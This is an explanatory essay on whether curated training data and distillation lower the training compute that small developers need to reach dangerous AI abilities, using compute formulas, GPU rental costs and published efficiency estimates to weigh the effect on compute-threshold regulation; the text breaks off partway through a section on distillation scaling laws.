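# Does better training data let small developers build dangerous AI without frontier compute?

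## What is the question, and what do its terms mean?

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. It is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. Models trained with more compute have generally been more capable, so lawmakers and forecasters use compute as a guide to how dangerous a model could be. The European Union's AI Act, for example, puts extra duties on developers who train models with more than 10^25 FLOP. Forecasters use the cost of compute to estimate when others will be able to afford an ability that only the richest companies have today.

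Both practices depend on dangerous abilities continuing to require a lot of compute, and better training data could reduce that requirement. If choosing better text lets a developer reach the same ability with a tenth of the compute, a model below the legal threshold can have abilities that lawmakers expected only above it, and the forecaster's date will be too late. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) counts this kind of drop in required compute among the main ways governments could lose the power to restrain AI. It argues that compute rules work only while advanced models need large clusters of chips that a government can monitor, and while any models that can be trained below the threshold remain harmless.

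How quickly the second condition fails depends on software progress. Software progress is the yearly fall in the training compute needed for a fixed ability, from better algorithms and better data together. Barnett cites estimates from threefold to sixtyfold a year. Suppose a dangerous ability first appears in a model that took 10^26 FLOP to train. A developer with 10^24 FLOP could reproduce it after a little over four years if progress is threefold a year, or in under fourteen months if it is sixtyfold.

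That sum assumes small training runs gain as much from each improvement as large ones do, which is an open question. It also doesn't show how much of the progress comes from data. A newsletter essay from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, gives a best guess that efficiency improves tenfold a year (with an 80% interval of 2 to 50). The essay notes that this figure is odd, because GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years apart, should then differ about a millionfold in efficiency, yet their designs are not very different. Its two explanations are that developers have moved from raw web text to heavily processed and often machine-written material, and that a few design changes help more in larger training runs. A developer with little compute might download or copy good data, but it would gain little from improvements that help only in huge runs.

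### How developers train a language model

A language model is a long list of numbers, called parameters, and a fixed scheme for combining them. Small models have a few billion parameters, and the largest have a trillion or more. The model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that could come next.

Pretraining is the long first stage of training. The model predicts the next token across trillions of tokens of text, and after each batch the training program adjusts the parameters slightly to make the correct token more probable. This produces a base model, which encodes a great deal of information about the world but mostly continues whatever text a user gives it.

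Fine-tuning trains the model further on a much smaller set of chosen examples, such as questions with good answers or papers from one specialty. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts at a task, a grader scores them, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. The grader can be a person, another model or a program that checks whether code runs. Both stages come after pretraining, and researchers call them post-training.

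Post-training has usually taken little compute compared with pretraining. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, put fine-tuning at around 1% of pretraining compute in most cases. The largest share they knew of was about 14%, excluding a small robotics model. They also cite estimates that improvements made after pretraining can help a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would. Post-training's share of compute has since grown for some models. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, report that the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 20% of the compute for its reasoning model R1 on post-training.

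### What a training run costs

A simple formula gives the compute of a pretraining run:

C = 6ND

Here N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. *Estimation*, Epoch AI's guide to filling in its database of models, explains the 6. Running one token forward through the network takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working backwards to find how each parameter should change takes about four more, for a total of about six. If the developer goes over the same text twice, D doubles. Mixture-of-experts models use only part of the network for each token, so their N counts only the parameters in use.

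The formula 6ND estimates training compute as 6 × parameters (N) × training tokens (D). For a model with 7 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens of text, it gives 6 × (7 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12), or about 6.3 × 10^23 FLOP. It also matches a European Commission example, repeated in PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, in which 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens come to 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP.

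Converting FLOP into money requires knowing how fast a chip runs. Nvidia's H100, a common training chip, has a peak speed of just under 10^15 operations a second at the 16-bit precision usually used for training. Training runs lose time to memory and network delays and typically reach 30–50% of that peak, according to Epoch AI. At 40%, one H100 performs about 1.4 × 10^18 operations an hour. A run of 10^24 FLOP then takes about 700,000 GPU-hours, or about a month on a thousand chips, and a run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 7 million GPU-hours.

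The table uses an H100 rental price of $2.95 an hour, the rate on 28 November 2026 according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026).

| Training run | FLOP | H100-hours | Rental cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fine-tuning at 1% of a 10^25 FLOP model | 10^23 | 70,000 | $0.2 million |
| 7 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | 6.3 × 10^23 | 440,000 | $1.3 million |
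| Upper limit for a "small developer" | 10^24 | 700,000 | $2.1 million |
| The AI Act's line | 10^25 | 7 million | $21 million |

The dollar figures are approximate. In mid-October, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported $2.74 for completed rentals and a median of $3.53 for advertised ones, which would put the cost of a 10^24 FLOP run between $1.9 million and $2.5 million. The price of year-long contracts rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 by March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*. The table also includes only the cost of one successful final run, not the experiments, failures, staff and data that come before it.

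From here on, "small developer" means one who can use at most about 10^24 FLOP on a final training run. The cost of such a run, two million dollars, is well beyond a hobbyist but within reach of a start-up, a university consortium or a well-funded criminal group. A "compute-poor laboratory" is a company with roughly a tenth of a frontier company's compute. It is much bigger than a small developer, so its successes are weak evidence about what a small developer could do.

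### How data can stand in for compute

The formula C = 6ND doesn't account for the quality of the training text. Training a given model on a trillion tokens of spam takes as much compute as training it on a trillion tokens of textbooks, but the resulting models differ in what they can do.

The compute multiplier is the compute needed to reach a given test score with the old training data, divided by the compute needed to reach the same score with the new data. To measure it, a developer trains several models of increasing size on the same kind of text and plots their scores, with training compute on the horizontal axis, then cleans up the text and repeats the exercise. If the cleaning helped, the new curve lies to the left of the old one, because each score now takes less compute. If a score of 60% used to take 10^24 FLOP and now takes 2.5 × 10^23, the multiplier is 4. The developer can reach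 the same score with a quarter of the compute, or use the full 10^24 FLOP to get a model that would have needed 4 × 10^24 with the old data, provided the multiplier is still 4 at that higher score.

The compute multiplier from better data may change with scale, so a value measured at one scale is only a guess at another. If the new curve is steeper than the old one, the gap between them widens as compute grows. The Epoch AI essay describes an experiment in which the transformer, the design behind current language models, needed 6.3 times less compute than an older design at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times less at 3 × 10^16. Those scales are very small, and the experiment compared architectures, not data, though the essay says better data might change the slope as well. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which estimates software progress from models' scores, also suggests that compute requirements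 might fall faster at 10^25 FLOP than at 10^21. There were too few models to test this, so the paper assumes one rate at every scale. Better data could plausibly help large runs less than small ones, because the best text is scarce and a large run will exhaust it sooner.

Multipliers also differ by task. Training on worked mathematics problems may save a lot of compute on mathematics tests but none on questions about viruses. Erben and colleagues find that compute predicts average performance across many tasks but doesn't reliably predict performance on any single task, and misuse usually depends on a few specific tasks.

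Data can save compute by three main routes:

- Data curation is choosing, cleaning, deduplicating and mixing training text so that less of the run goes on material that teaches the model little.
- Distillation is training a student model on the outputs or output probabilities of a stronger teacher model, so that the student gets cleaner lessons than raw text offers.
- Adding specialist material, such as papers and protocols from one field, gives a model knowledge that it would otherwise pick up only slowly from general text, or never.

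Synthetic data, meaning training material that a model has written or rewritten, can serve any of these purposes. Both synthetic data and distillation rely on an earlier model, the teacher, so any estimate of the compute needed to train the new model, the student, must either include the teacher's training or leave it out. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* excludes distilled models from its estimates because the extra compute behind them could distort the relation between a model's own training compute and its ability. Whether to count the teacher's compute depends on the question. A small developer with access to a teacher spends almost nothing on the teacher's training, so its budget only has to cover the student's. But someone else paid for that larger training run, and a multiplier based on the student's compute alone does not show that the ability can arise without it.

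### Three claims that people run together

"Small developers will be able to build dangerous AI" can mean three things, and each needs different evidence. It can mean that a small developer trains a dangerous model from scratch, adapts a model somebody else has released, or matches the frontier (the most capable models of the day) in every capability.

The compute multiplier matters most when a developer trains a model from scratch. If an ability currently takes 10^26 FLOP, a small developer with 10^24 FLOP needs improvements that together cut the required compute by a factor of 100. Those improvements must work at the developer's own scale and for that particular ability, and the developer must be able to obtain the data and methods behind them.

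Adapting a released model is far cheaper than training one from scratch, because the original developer has already paid for pretraining. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists fine-tuning, distillation and reusing existing models among the ways to gain capability while staying under a compute threshold, and puts fine-tuning at typically less than 1% of pretraining compute. For a model that took 10^25 FLOP to pretrain, 1% costs about $200,000 in rented chips. Savings in pretraining therefore make little difference to a developer who adapts a released model. What the developer can achieve depends on which open-weight models exist (models whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify) and whether a modest amount of extra training can add a missing ability or restore one that the original developer suppressed. Running the adapted model takes little hardware. Barnett notes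 that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but a few can run it.

Matching the frontier is the hardest, since frontier companies can also use better data and have more compute to use it with. Erben and colleagues observe that the industry has tended to put efficiency gains into larger models rather than cutting its spending. A small developer may therefore always trail by some lag, the time between a frontier model reaching a score and an open-weight or cheaper model reaching it. This lag offers limited reassurance, because helping with a particular attack takes a fixed level of ability, which a developer can pass without ever catching the frontier.

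People often use evidence for one of these claims to argue for another. In *Small models, big threats*, Puri (2026) simulated the computing needs of disinformation, voice-cloning and other fraud campaigns and found that nearly all would run on consumer-grade hardware. He calls the models involved "low-compute", meaning that they have under 30 billion parameters. The label refers to the compute needed to run a model, but training a 30-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens takes 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP, nearly three times a small developer's limit. The simulations are evidence about what people could do with models that others have already trained. They don't test whether small developers could train such models from scratch.

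### Test scores and real help

A dangerous capability here means an ability that gives real help in causing serious harm, such as attacking computer networks or developing biological weapons. Most measurements of compute savings use benchmarks, standard sets of test questions. In Puri's data on more than 5,000 open models, the model size needed to average 35% on six general benchmarks fell about tenfold in a year. Puri adds that a model with a high score may not be useful, and that many people suspect developers of fitting their models to the tests. The Epoch AI essay raises the same concern but discounts the measured progress only a little, because models carry some of what they learn over to new tasks.

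The discount should probably be larger for savings that come from data, because picking text that resembles the test is among the easiest ways to raise a score. The resulting multiplier can be real for the test but much smaller for other tasks. Even a real gain in ability doesn't translate directly into harm. Heim and Koessler call compute a crude proxy for capability and "an even cruder proxy" for the risk of large-scale harm, and Erben and colleagues add that the risk from a given ability changes as defences improve.

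An uplift trial gives more direct evidence. Researchers give some participants a model and others only ordinary tools, such as a search engine, then compare how far each group gets with a safe stand-in for the dangerous task. A small model trained on well-chosen text could match a much larger one on a written biology exam but still help less in such a trial, where participants run into problems the exam didn't cover.

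## How much training compute does better-chosen text save?

Pretraining a model with N parameters takes about 6N operations per token, whether the token comes from a chemistry textbook or a cookie notice. Data curation saves compute by removing unhelpful text such as cookie notices. In a controlled experiment from 2026, small models trained on public text from 2025 needed about a twelfth as much compute to reach the same scores as models trained on 2019 text. The saving is probably smaller for a model near the small developer's limit of 10^24 FLOP, and frontier developers benefit from better text too.

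### How web pages become training text

Most curation starts from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. *CuraWeb* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Chinese company Meituan reduced twelve years of this archive to two trillion tokens of English, and reports how many documents remained after most of the steps.

The first step is to run a program that extracts the main text from each web page. *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025) notes that pages also contain navigation text, adverts and boilerplate. Without extraction, a model would spend part of its training learning to predict menus, including the same menu repeated on every page of a site. A language classifier then discards pages that aren't in English.

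The Meituan team then removed duplicates. It fingerprinted every document and kept one per fingerprint, which cut 184.9 billion documents to 41.4 billion. A blacklist of spam and adult sites removed another 2.3 billion. The team later looked for near-copies, first by comparing short runs of words and then by comparing numerical summaries of each page's meaning. The second comparison catches pages such as tax calculators for different states, which differ only in their figures. Some groups of these near-copies held hundreds of thousands of pages. Training on a near-copy takes as much compute as training on a new page, but the model learns much less from it.

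Removing every duplicate can still make training data worse, because people tend to copy good pages. In *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*, Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025) trained models with 7 billion parameters on 138 billion tokens from DCLM-Baseline, a heavily filtered public corpus. A random sample of documents gave an average score of 44.4 on 22 tasks. Removing all near-duplicates before sampling lowered the score to 41.7, because widely copied pages were no longer more likely to be selected. Keeping whole groups of copies together lowered it to 34.1. The best method, which scored 46.1, used the number of copies as a sign of quality, combined it with a classifier's score, and kept one copy of each chosen document.

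Filtering removes bad pages that deduplication leaves behind. Simple rules catch garbled text, for example by measuring what share of the characters are letters. These rules also throw out mathematics, which is full of symbols. With the usual thresholds, the Meituan team would have kept 12.7 billion of its 39.1 billion documents. It loosened the rules and kept 34.2 billion.

A classifier then scored the documents on qualities that the rules can't measure, such as coherence, logic and knowledge. OpenAI's GPT-4o graded 500,000 documents, and the classifier, a model with 300 million parameters, learned to reproduce those grades before scoring the whole collection. Dropping documents with poor writing, coherence, completeness or safety scores left 23.2 billion. A clear explanation puts related facts and reasoning steps close together, so a model can learn from one page what it might otherwise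 need many muddled pages to learn.

Other developers filter much more strictly. DCLM-Baseline starts with RefinedWeb, an already filtered corpus, and keeps only the tenth of documents that a classifier ranks highest. *Ultra-FineWeb* (2025) also tests its classifiers by training models on the text each one selects. This guards against classifiers that pick scholarly-looking text from which a model learns little.

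Mixing means choosing how much of the training run goes to web pages, code, scientific papers and other sources. The *Ruyi2 Technical Report* (2026) describes setting a weight for each source and showing the model verified, high-value material more often. The mix matters because a model learns little about a subject that rarely appears in its training text, however clean that text is. Li and colleagues argue that strict filters make this problem worse by narrowing the range of topics, so they sample for variety as well as quality. Their corpus raised the average score of a 3-billion-parameter model by 1.8% over strong public alternatives. This small gain suggests that most of the easy improvements are already in the public corpora.

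The last step is repetition, because the best text is scarce. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured how much a model gains from seeing text again. Suppose a model makes R passes, or epochs, over U unique tokens, so that it processes D = RU tokens in all. Chai and Xiong find the amount of fresh text, U_eq, that would have given the same model the same loss in a single pass. (Loss is the model's average error when it predicts text held back from training.) The value of a repeated token is then

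η = (U_eq − U) / (D − U)

η is 1 if a model learns as much from repeated text as from fresh text, and 0 if it learns nothing from repeats. In models of 23 million to 361 million parameters, a token in the second epoch was worth 0.87 to 1.02 fresh tokens. The average value of repeats fell to one half after roughly 2.7 × (D/N)^0.24 epochs, where D/N is the number of tokens per parameter. That is about five epochs at 20 tokens per parameter and about ten at 300. For the same number of tokens, a developer can therefore reuse good text more times when training a small model than a large one.

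### What better text saved between 2019 and 2025

Forecasters long attributed any improvement in models that compute couldn't explain to better algorithms. The researcher Beren Millidge argues that most of this improvement came from better data, and Epoch AI calls his the best argument for that position. Developers now pay a great deal for text aimed at the tasks they want models to do. Surge AI, which sells training data, had revenue of over $1 billion by August 2025. This spending shows that companies value data, but it doesn't measure how much compute the data saves them. Millidge proposed testing the effect of data directly by training old and new model designs on old and new text, with the same compute, to see whether the change in design or the change in text matters more.

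Patel and Han published an experiment of this kind in September 2026. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one public corpus and one open model recipe, meaning the network's design, the method for adjusting its parameters, and settings such as the size of each adjustment. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo-2. The corpora run from OpenWebText, which has about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, to Ultra-FineWeb, which has about 1.1 trillion tokens.

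Patel and Han trained combinations of these at five compute budgets between 10^17 and 10^19 FLOP. At each budget they varied model size, and with it the number of tokens, to find the best split. Every model used the same tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. Loss on a fixed text would have favoured whichever corpus resembled that text, so they compared scores on OLMES, a collection of ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple choice. They repeated the runs behind their main curves at least three times from different random starting points.

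At 10^19 FLOP, moving from the 2019 corpus to the 2025 one gave a compute multiplier of 12.0. Moving from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 one gave 3.7. Six years separate the two, so the yearly rates are the sixth roots:

12.0^(1/6) ≈ 1.51 for data

3.7^(1/6) ≈ 1.24 for models

The savings from better text and a better training recipe overlap. Patel and Han measured a joint efficiency gain of 1.57 times a year when both changed, which compounds to about 15 times over six years. Multiplying the separate gains, 12.0 from text and 3.7 from the recipe, would give 44. A developer who already had 2025 text therefore gained only about another 25% in efficiency from the 2025 recipe. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found the same kind of overlap among design changes, which together cut compute by a factor of 7.9, although their separate savings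 multiplied to 21.7. Forecasts that multiply separately measured improvements will usually overestimate the total saving.

Patel and Han consider the gains from data and models mostly independent, because a data effect plus a model effect explained 88% of the variation in scores across their grid of combinations. Both findings can hold, since the compute needed to gain another point changes as the score rises. Two changes can therefore each add points to a test score without their compute savings multiplying.

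The experiment was small, since a run of 10^19 FLOP takes about seven hours on one H100 chip and uses a hundred-thousandth of a small developer's budget. The benchmarks are easy and written in ordinary English, which affects which text looks good. The Pile, a corpus with biomedical papers, patents, court opinions and code, did much worse than OpenWebText. Patel and Han suspect that its specialist material did little for these tests. The ranking could be different on a test of biology or programming. Patel and Han also left out synthetic data and text written by paid experts, so their figure of 12.0 mainly reflects better collection and filtering of public web pages.

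### Does the saving survive in larger runs?

Patel and Han doubt that the savings carry over fully to large models. Junk text wastes a small model's limited capacity, whereas a large model may be able to learn something from it. Strict filtering also leaves less text. They argue that a large run would have to repeat the filtered corpus dozens of times, and would do better with more text of lower average quality.

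Fang and colleagues found that filtered text still works well when repeated a more moderate number of times. Ten epochs of DCLM-Baseline beat one epoch of RefinedWeb, the ten-times-larger corpus it was filtered from. This held across several compute budgets, up to about 1.9 × 10^22 FLOP (a model of 12.6 billion parameters trained on 252 billion tokens). The result depended on stronger weight decay, a setting that keeps parameters small and discourages memorising. With the default setting, the ten-epoch model scored 0.489 on a 22-task measure. Doubling the weight decay raised that to 0.523, compared with 0.550 for a single epoch of fresh DCLM-Baseline text.

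*Repetition over Diversity* (2026) reports the same pattern for German, where good text is scarcer. Models trained for up to seven epochs on a small, high-quality selection did better than models trained for one epoch on a larger, less strictly filtered selection.

A small developer is unlikely to need even ten epochs, let alone dozens. A common rule for efficient training is about 20 tokens per parameter. At that ratio, 10^24 FLOP trains a model of about 91 billion parameters on 1.8 trillion tokens, which is less than half of DCLM-Baseline's 3.8 trillion. A developer who wanted a model that is cheaper to run might train 7 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, which would take about four passes through the corpus. A run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP would need about 41 trillion tokens at the 20-to-1 ratio, or almost eleven epochs. Frontier developers often use far more tokens per parameter than that,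 so the shortage of good text mainly affects them.

Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, looked for the point at which filtering stops helping. They took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, made five filtered versions of it, and trained models of many sizes until they stopped improving. Models with at least 330 million parameters eventually did best on the unfiltered sample. A model with 15 million parameters showed no sign of ever doing better on the unfiltered sample than on four of the five filtered versions. Larger models could also gain from documents whose words the researchers had shuffled, perhaps because related words such as "France" and "Paris" still appear together.

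The compute at which unfiltered text overtakes filtered text rises quickly with the amount of text available. For all 240 trillion tokens in their version of Common Crawl, Mohri and colleagues project that unfiltered text would overtake text selected by RefinedWeb's filters at around 10^30 FLOP. That is a million times a small developer's compute budget and about two thousand times their estimate for the largest current pretraining runs. The projection is a long extrapolation, since their largest sample had 10 billion tokens. But they expect filtering to remain important wherever compute is the bottleneck, as it is for a small developer.

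So curated text should help a small developer more, proportionally, than it helps a frontier company. How much more is hard to say, because the best corpus changes with the size of the run. Ardalani, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs*, made 23 versions of Common Crawl text, a collection they call QualityPajama. Some were filtered or deduplicated to different degrees, and others contained text that a model had rewritten. They trained over 2,000 models of 100 million to 8 billion parameters and fitted each dataset's results to a formula:

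Loss = A·D^(−α) + B·N^(−β) + E

The first term shrinks as the model sees more tokens, and the second shrinks as it gains parameters. E is the error that would remain with unlimited amounts of both. Every part of the formula changed between datasets, whereas only A would have changed if better text simply multiplied the value of each token. The curves for different datasets therefore had different slopes and often crossed. A dataset that does better than another in a small trial can do worse in the full run, so a developer who can run only small trials may choose the worse dataset.

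In QualityPajama, removing exact duplicates cut the text by only 17% but appeared to cut the compute needed by a factor of 100, and removing looser near-copies appeared to cut it by a factor of 300. These figures deserve little weight. They come from fitted curves that extend well beyond the models Ardalani and colleagues trained, and the curves are so flat that a 10% error in the loss changes the implied compute by a factor of more than two. The fitted value of E also fell from 0.50 to 0.05 when exact duplicates were removed, although E should depend mainly on how predictable the test text is, which deduplicating the training text doesn't change.

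Lower estimates agree fairly well. Gundlach and colleagues cite a comparison of public corpora at 10^20 to 10^22 FLOP, in which the makers of DCLM-Baseline claimed a tenfold saving but most older web corpora were within a factor of three of one another. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) examines nanochat, a small open model that matches GPT-2's scores at one six-hundredth of the cost, and tentatively attributes a factor of eight to better text. Cheaper hardware and better methods would explain the rest. Nobody has run the Patel and Han comparison at 10^24 FLOP, but a reasonable guess is that moving from the web corpora of around 2019 to the best public ones of 2025 would reduce the compute needed at that scale by a factor of three to ten.

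### Why gains in model design favour large runs

Model design shows the opposite pattern. Gundlach and colleagues find that better algorithms have helped small training runs much less than large ones. They find that most design changes reduce the compute needed by roughly the same factor at any scale. They tested activation functions, normalisation, position encodings, learning-rate schedules and optimisers, and few of these even halved the compute.

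The switch from the LSTM to the transformer was different. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and carries a running summary forward. Suppose its loss, above the floor that no model can beat, falls as C^(−a) and a transformer's falls as C^(−b), with b larger than a. Setting the two losses equal shows that f(C), the factor by which the transformer reduces the compute needed to match the LSTM, is proportional to C^(1−a/b) and so grows with compute. The widening gap Epoch AI describes between the transformer and an older design comes from these experiments.

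A second gain that grows with scale came in 2022, when researchers corrected a widely used rule for dividing compute between parameters and tokens. The old rule wasted little compute in small training runs but a lot in large ones.

Together with smaller improvements, these two changes give an estimated 3,360-fold saving in compute between 2012 and 2023 for a run of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP. For a run of about 10^15 FLOP, the total saving is less than 100-fold, even after adding rough allowances for better data and tokenizers. The 3,360-fold figure relies on extrapolation, because the largest transformer in the scaling experiments had 29 million parameters.

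A small developer's limit of 10^24 FLOP is well above the 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP at which Gundlach and colleagues calculate the 3,360-fold saving, so such a developer gets the full benefit of the transformer and of the corrected rule. The small runs that gained little in the study used 10^16 FLOP or less, a hundred-millionth of that limit. A small developer would miss only the improvements that start to help above 10^24 FLOP. Frontier companies may have found some since 2023, when the period studied ends.

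### Why estimates of software progress disagree

Estimates of total software progress, from data and algorithms together, range from about 1.6 to 10 times a year. The two highest figures in the table below come from studies of existing models and from judgement. The figure of about 3 comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). That paper analysed more than 200 published results from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every 8 months, with a 90% interval of 2 to 22 months.

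| Estimate | Times less compute each year | Interval | What it covers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patel and Han | 1.57 | 1.49 to 1.65 (one standard deviation) | Pretraining, new small models, 2019–2025 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1 | None given | Algorithms only, extrapolated to large runs, 2012–2023 |
| Ho and colleagues | 2.8 | 1.5 to 64 (90%) | Pretraining, published models, 2012–2023 |
| Epoch AI | 10 | 2 to 50 (80%) | All training, including post-training; a best guess |

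Much of the disagreement comes from scale. Patel and Han trained models too small to benefit from methods that help in large runs. Ho and colleagues studied a period in which training runs grew enormously, and they attributed all unexplained improvement to the passing of time. If everyone switched once from LSTMs to transformers and then only built bigger models, the compute saved relative to an LSTM would keep growing, and this method would show steady progress even though nobody had invented anything more. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that a series of growing transformers would appear to improve by about 63% a year compared with LSTMs, and not at all compared with an ordinary transformer.

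The choice of test also affects the estimates. Ho and colleagues measured how well models predict two fixed collections of text, whereas Patel and Han measured how well models answer questions. Filtering for educational pages can teach a model to answer questions without making it better at predicting an arbitrary document, so tests of prediction probably understate what data contributes. Epoch AI's figure is higher partly because it includes post-training, which most of the other estimates leave out. It also draws on studies that sometimes include distilled models without counting the compute used by the teacher model.

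Finally, researchers who base estimates on existing models have to guess at what they can't observe, and they often assume that every company has equally good methods at any given time. Epoch AI reports the economist Parker Whitfill's criticism that this assumption could make one estimate as much as nine times too high. Patel and Han avoided this problem by controlling their own training runs, which is why their interval is so narrow, but it doesn't show whether the same rate holds in larger models.

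The share that comes from data differs just as much. In the Patel and Han experiment, data accounts for between about half and nine-tenths of the joint saving, counted in doublings, depending on whether it gets the credit for the overlap between the two savings. The share looks much smaller over the longer period that Ho and colleagues studied. They estimated a 22,000-fold total saving, and Gundlach and colleagues can explain all but a factor of 6.5 without data. Even if better text accounted for that whole remainder, it would supply under a fifth of the doublings.

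If curation improves by only 1.5 times a year, it can't be the main source of Epoch AI's tenfold annual rate, because something else would have to supply a further factor of 6.6. Millidge could still be right that most progress is data progress, but only if "data" includes synthetic text, distillation and the practice tasks that companies build for reinforcement learning. An outsider would find those much harder to copy than a list of filtered web pages.

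### Who can use the savings?

An average rate hides large differences between developers. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) studied 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. It separated each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, into four parts: training compute, progress shared by the whole field, an advantage specific to the developer, and a remainder specific to the model.

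Progress shared across developers cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 7.5 between the first period in the data, which ends in September 2023, and the last, which begins in July 2024. That is roughly 3.4 times a year, although the estimated reduction was already this large in the middle period and didn't grow afterwards. Some differences between developers were larger. Microsoft's models needed about 61 times less compute than small developers' models for the same score, while DeepSeek's needed 2.3 times less. Even within one company, after adjusting for release date, a model near the top of the efficiency range needed 41 times less compute than one near the bottom.

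Mertens and colleagues count datasets, teacher models, fine-tuning and engineering skill together as the developer's advantage, so the figure of 61 doesn't isolate the effect of better data. Part of that figure may also reflect training aimed at the test. On a mathematics benchmark, where such training is easier, the spread within companies rose from 41 to 186.

These advantages mattered less at the frontier. The compute used to train the top-scoring model grew about 5,000-fold over the period, and compute explained 80–90% of its performance. Efficiency mattered a great deal below the frontier. The compute needed to score 15% on MMLU-Pro, after correcting for guessing, fell 50-fold among major developers and nearly 8,000-fold when small developers are included. But 15% is a low score. Meta's Llama 2 scored 30% in 2023, and GPT-4.5 scored 85% in 2025. The 8,000-fold fall is therefore good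 evidence that the compute needed for weak abilities falls quickly, but much poorer evidence that the same is true for strong ones.

A small developer can download a great deal of curated text, though it has no access to other companies' private methods. *OPEN-1B* (2026) documents a training run whose roughly 450 billion tokens all came from public sources: DCLM-Baseline, the educational pages of the FineWeb corpus, openly licensed code, and a collection of mathematics and scientific papers. The team relied on others' filtering, added only three simple filters, and didn't remove the overlap between its two web corpora. Training a model of about a billion parameters on this much text takes 2.7 × 10^21 FLOP, or around $6,000 of rented H100 time at November 2026 prices.

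A small developer also has enough compute to curate text from scratch. If the 39.1 billion documents in Meituan's collection averaged 1,000 tokens, scoring them all with a 300-million-parameter classifier would take about 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP, around 2% of a small developer's limit. Finding out which selection works best takes more compute, because trials need to be close to the size of the final run. Fang and colleagues note that frontier companies reveal little about how they filter, so a small developer can't copy their methods.

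Good public text also doesn't bring a small developer closer to the frontier if the frontier company trains on equally good text. If a model with a dangerous ability took 10^26 FLOP to train on text as good as the best of 2025, that figure already includes the twelvefold saving over 2019 text. A small developer who downloads the same text still has only a hundredth of the compute needed. If better curation alone cut that requirement by a factor of 1.5 each year, closing the gap would take about eleven years.

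## How much does training on a stronger model's outputs save?

Distillation, which means training a student model on a stronger model's outputs, helps small developers catch up because frontier companies have no stronger model to learn from. Better web text does little to close the gap because everyone can use it. For a narrow skill such as competition mathematics, distillation can cut the student's training compute by a factor of a hundred or more. Across a broad range of abilities, the saving is probably several-fold. Neither figure includes the compute the frontier company used to train the teacher.

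### Matching probabilities and copying text

In ordinary pretraining, only the token that came next counts as correct. If a document contains "She poured the coffee into a mug", "cup" counts as wrong, although it would have fit just as well. A teacher model might give 60% to "cup", 30% to "mug" and almost nothing to "river". A student model trained to match those probabilities gets much more information from the same sentence.

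Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, write the loss for one token as

L = −τ² Σ_a σ_a(z_T/τ) · log σ_a(z_S/τ)

The sum runs over every token a in the vocabulary. The teacher and the student each produce raw scores, z_T and z_S, for every token, and σ turns those scores into probabilities that add up to 1. For a given teacher, the loss is smallest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's.

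The temperature, τ, controls how much the unlikely tokens count. If the teacher scores three tokens at 4, 2 and 0, a temperature of 1 gives probabilities of 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6%. A temperature of 2 gives 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%, so the student learns more about how the teacher ranks the unlikely tokens. A higher temperature also weakens the training signal by a factor of roughly τ², so the formula multiplies by τ² to compensate. Busbridge and colleagues got their best students with τ = 1.

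Researchers don't agree on why probability matching works. One explanation is that the relative probabilities of wrong answers carry information, for example, that "cup" is a much better mistake than "river". Another is that the teacher's probabilities are less noisy than the single word a writer happened to choose.

In the other, simpler form of distillation, the teacher writes text, such as worked solutions to problems, and the student trains on it as if a person had written it. Some researchers don't count this as distillation. Text carries less information per token than a full set of probabilities, but anyone who can query the teacher can collect it, whereas matching probabilities usually requires the teacher's parameters. The developer can also discard bad text. If the teacher solves a problem correctly in one attempt out of four, keeping only the correct attempts makes the training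 set better than the teacher's average work.

### When distillation beats ordinary training

Busbridge and colleagues trained students and teachers with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters, on up to 512 billion tokens of web text. They varied the teacher, the student and the number of tokens separately, and fitted a formula that predicts the student's loss to within about 1%. In outline it is

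L_S = L_T + g × (A/N_S^α + B/D_S^β)^γ

L_S is the student's loss, L_T is the teacher's loss, N_S is the student's number of parameters and D_S is the number of tokens it trains on. The bracket shrinks as the student gets bigger or trains on more tokens. The factor g depends on how good the teacher is relative to what the student could have achieved by ordinary training. It grows as the teacher improves, because a better teacher is harder to imitate.

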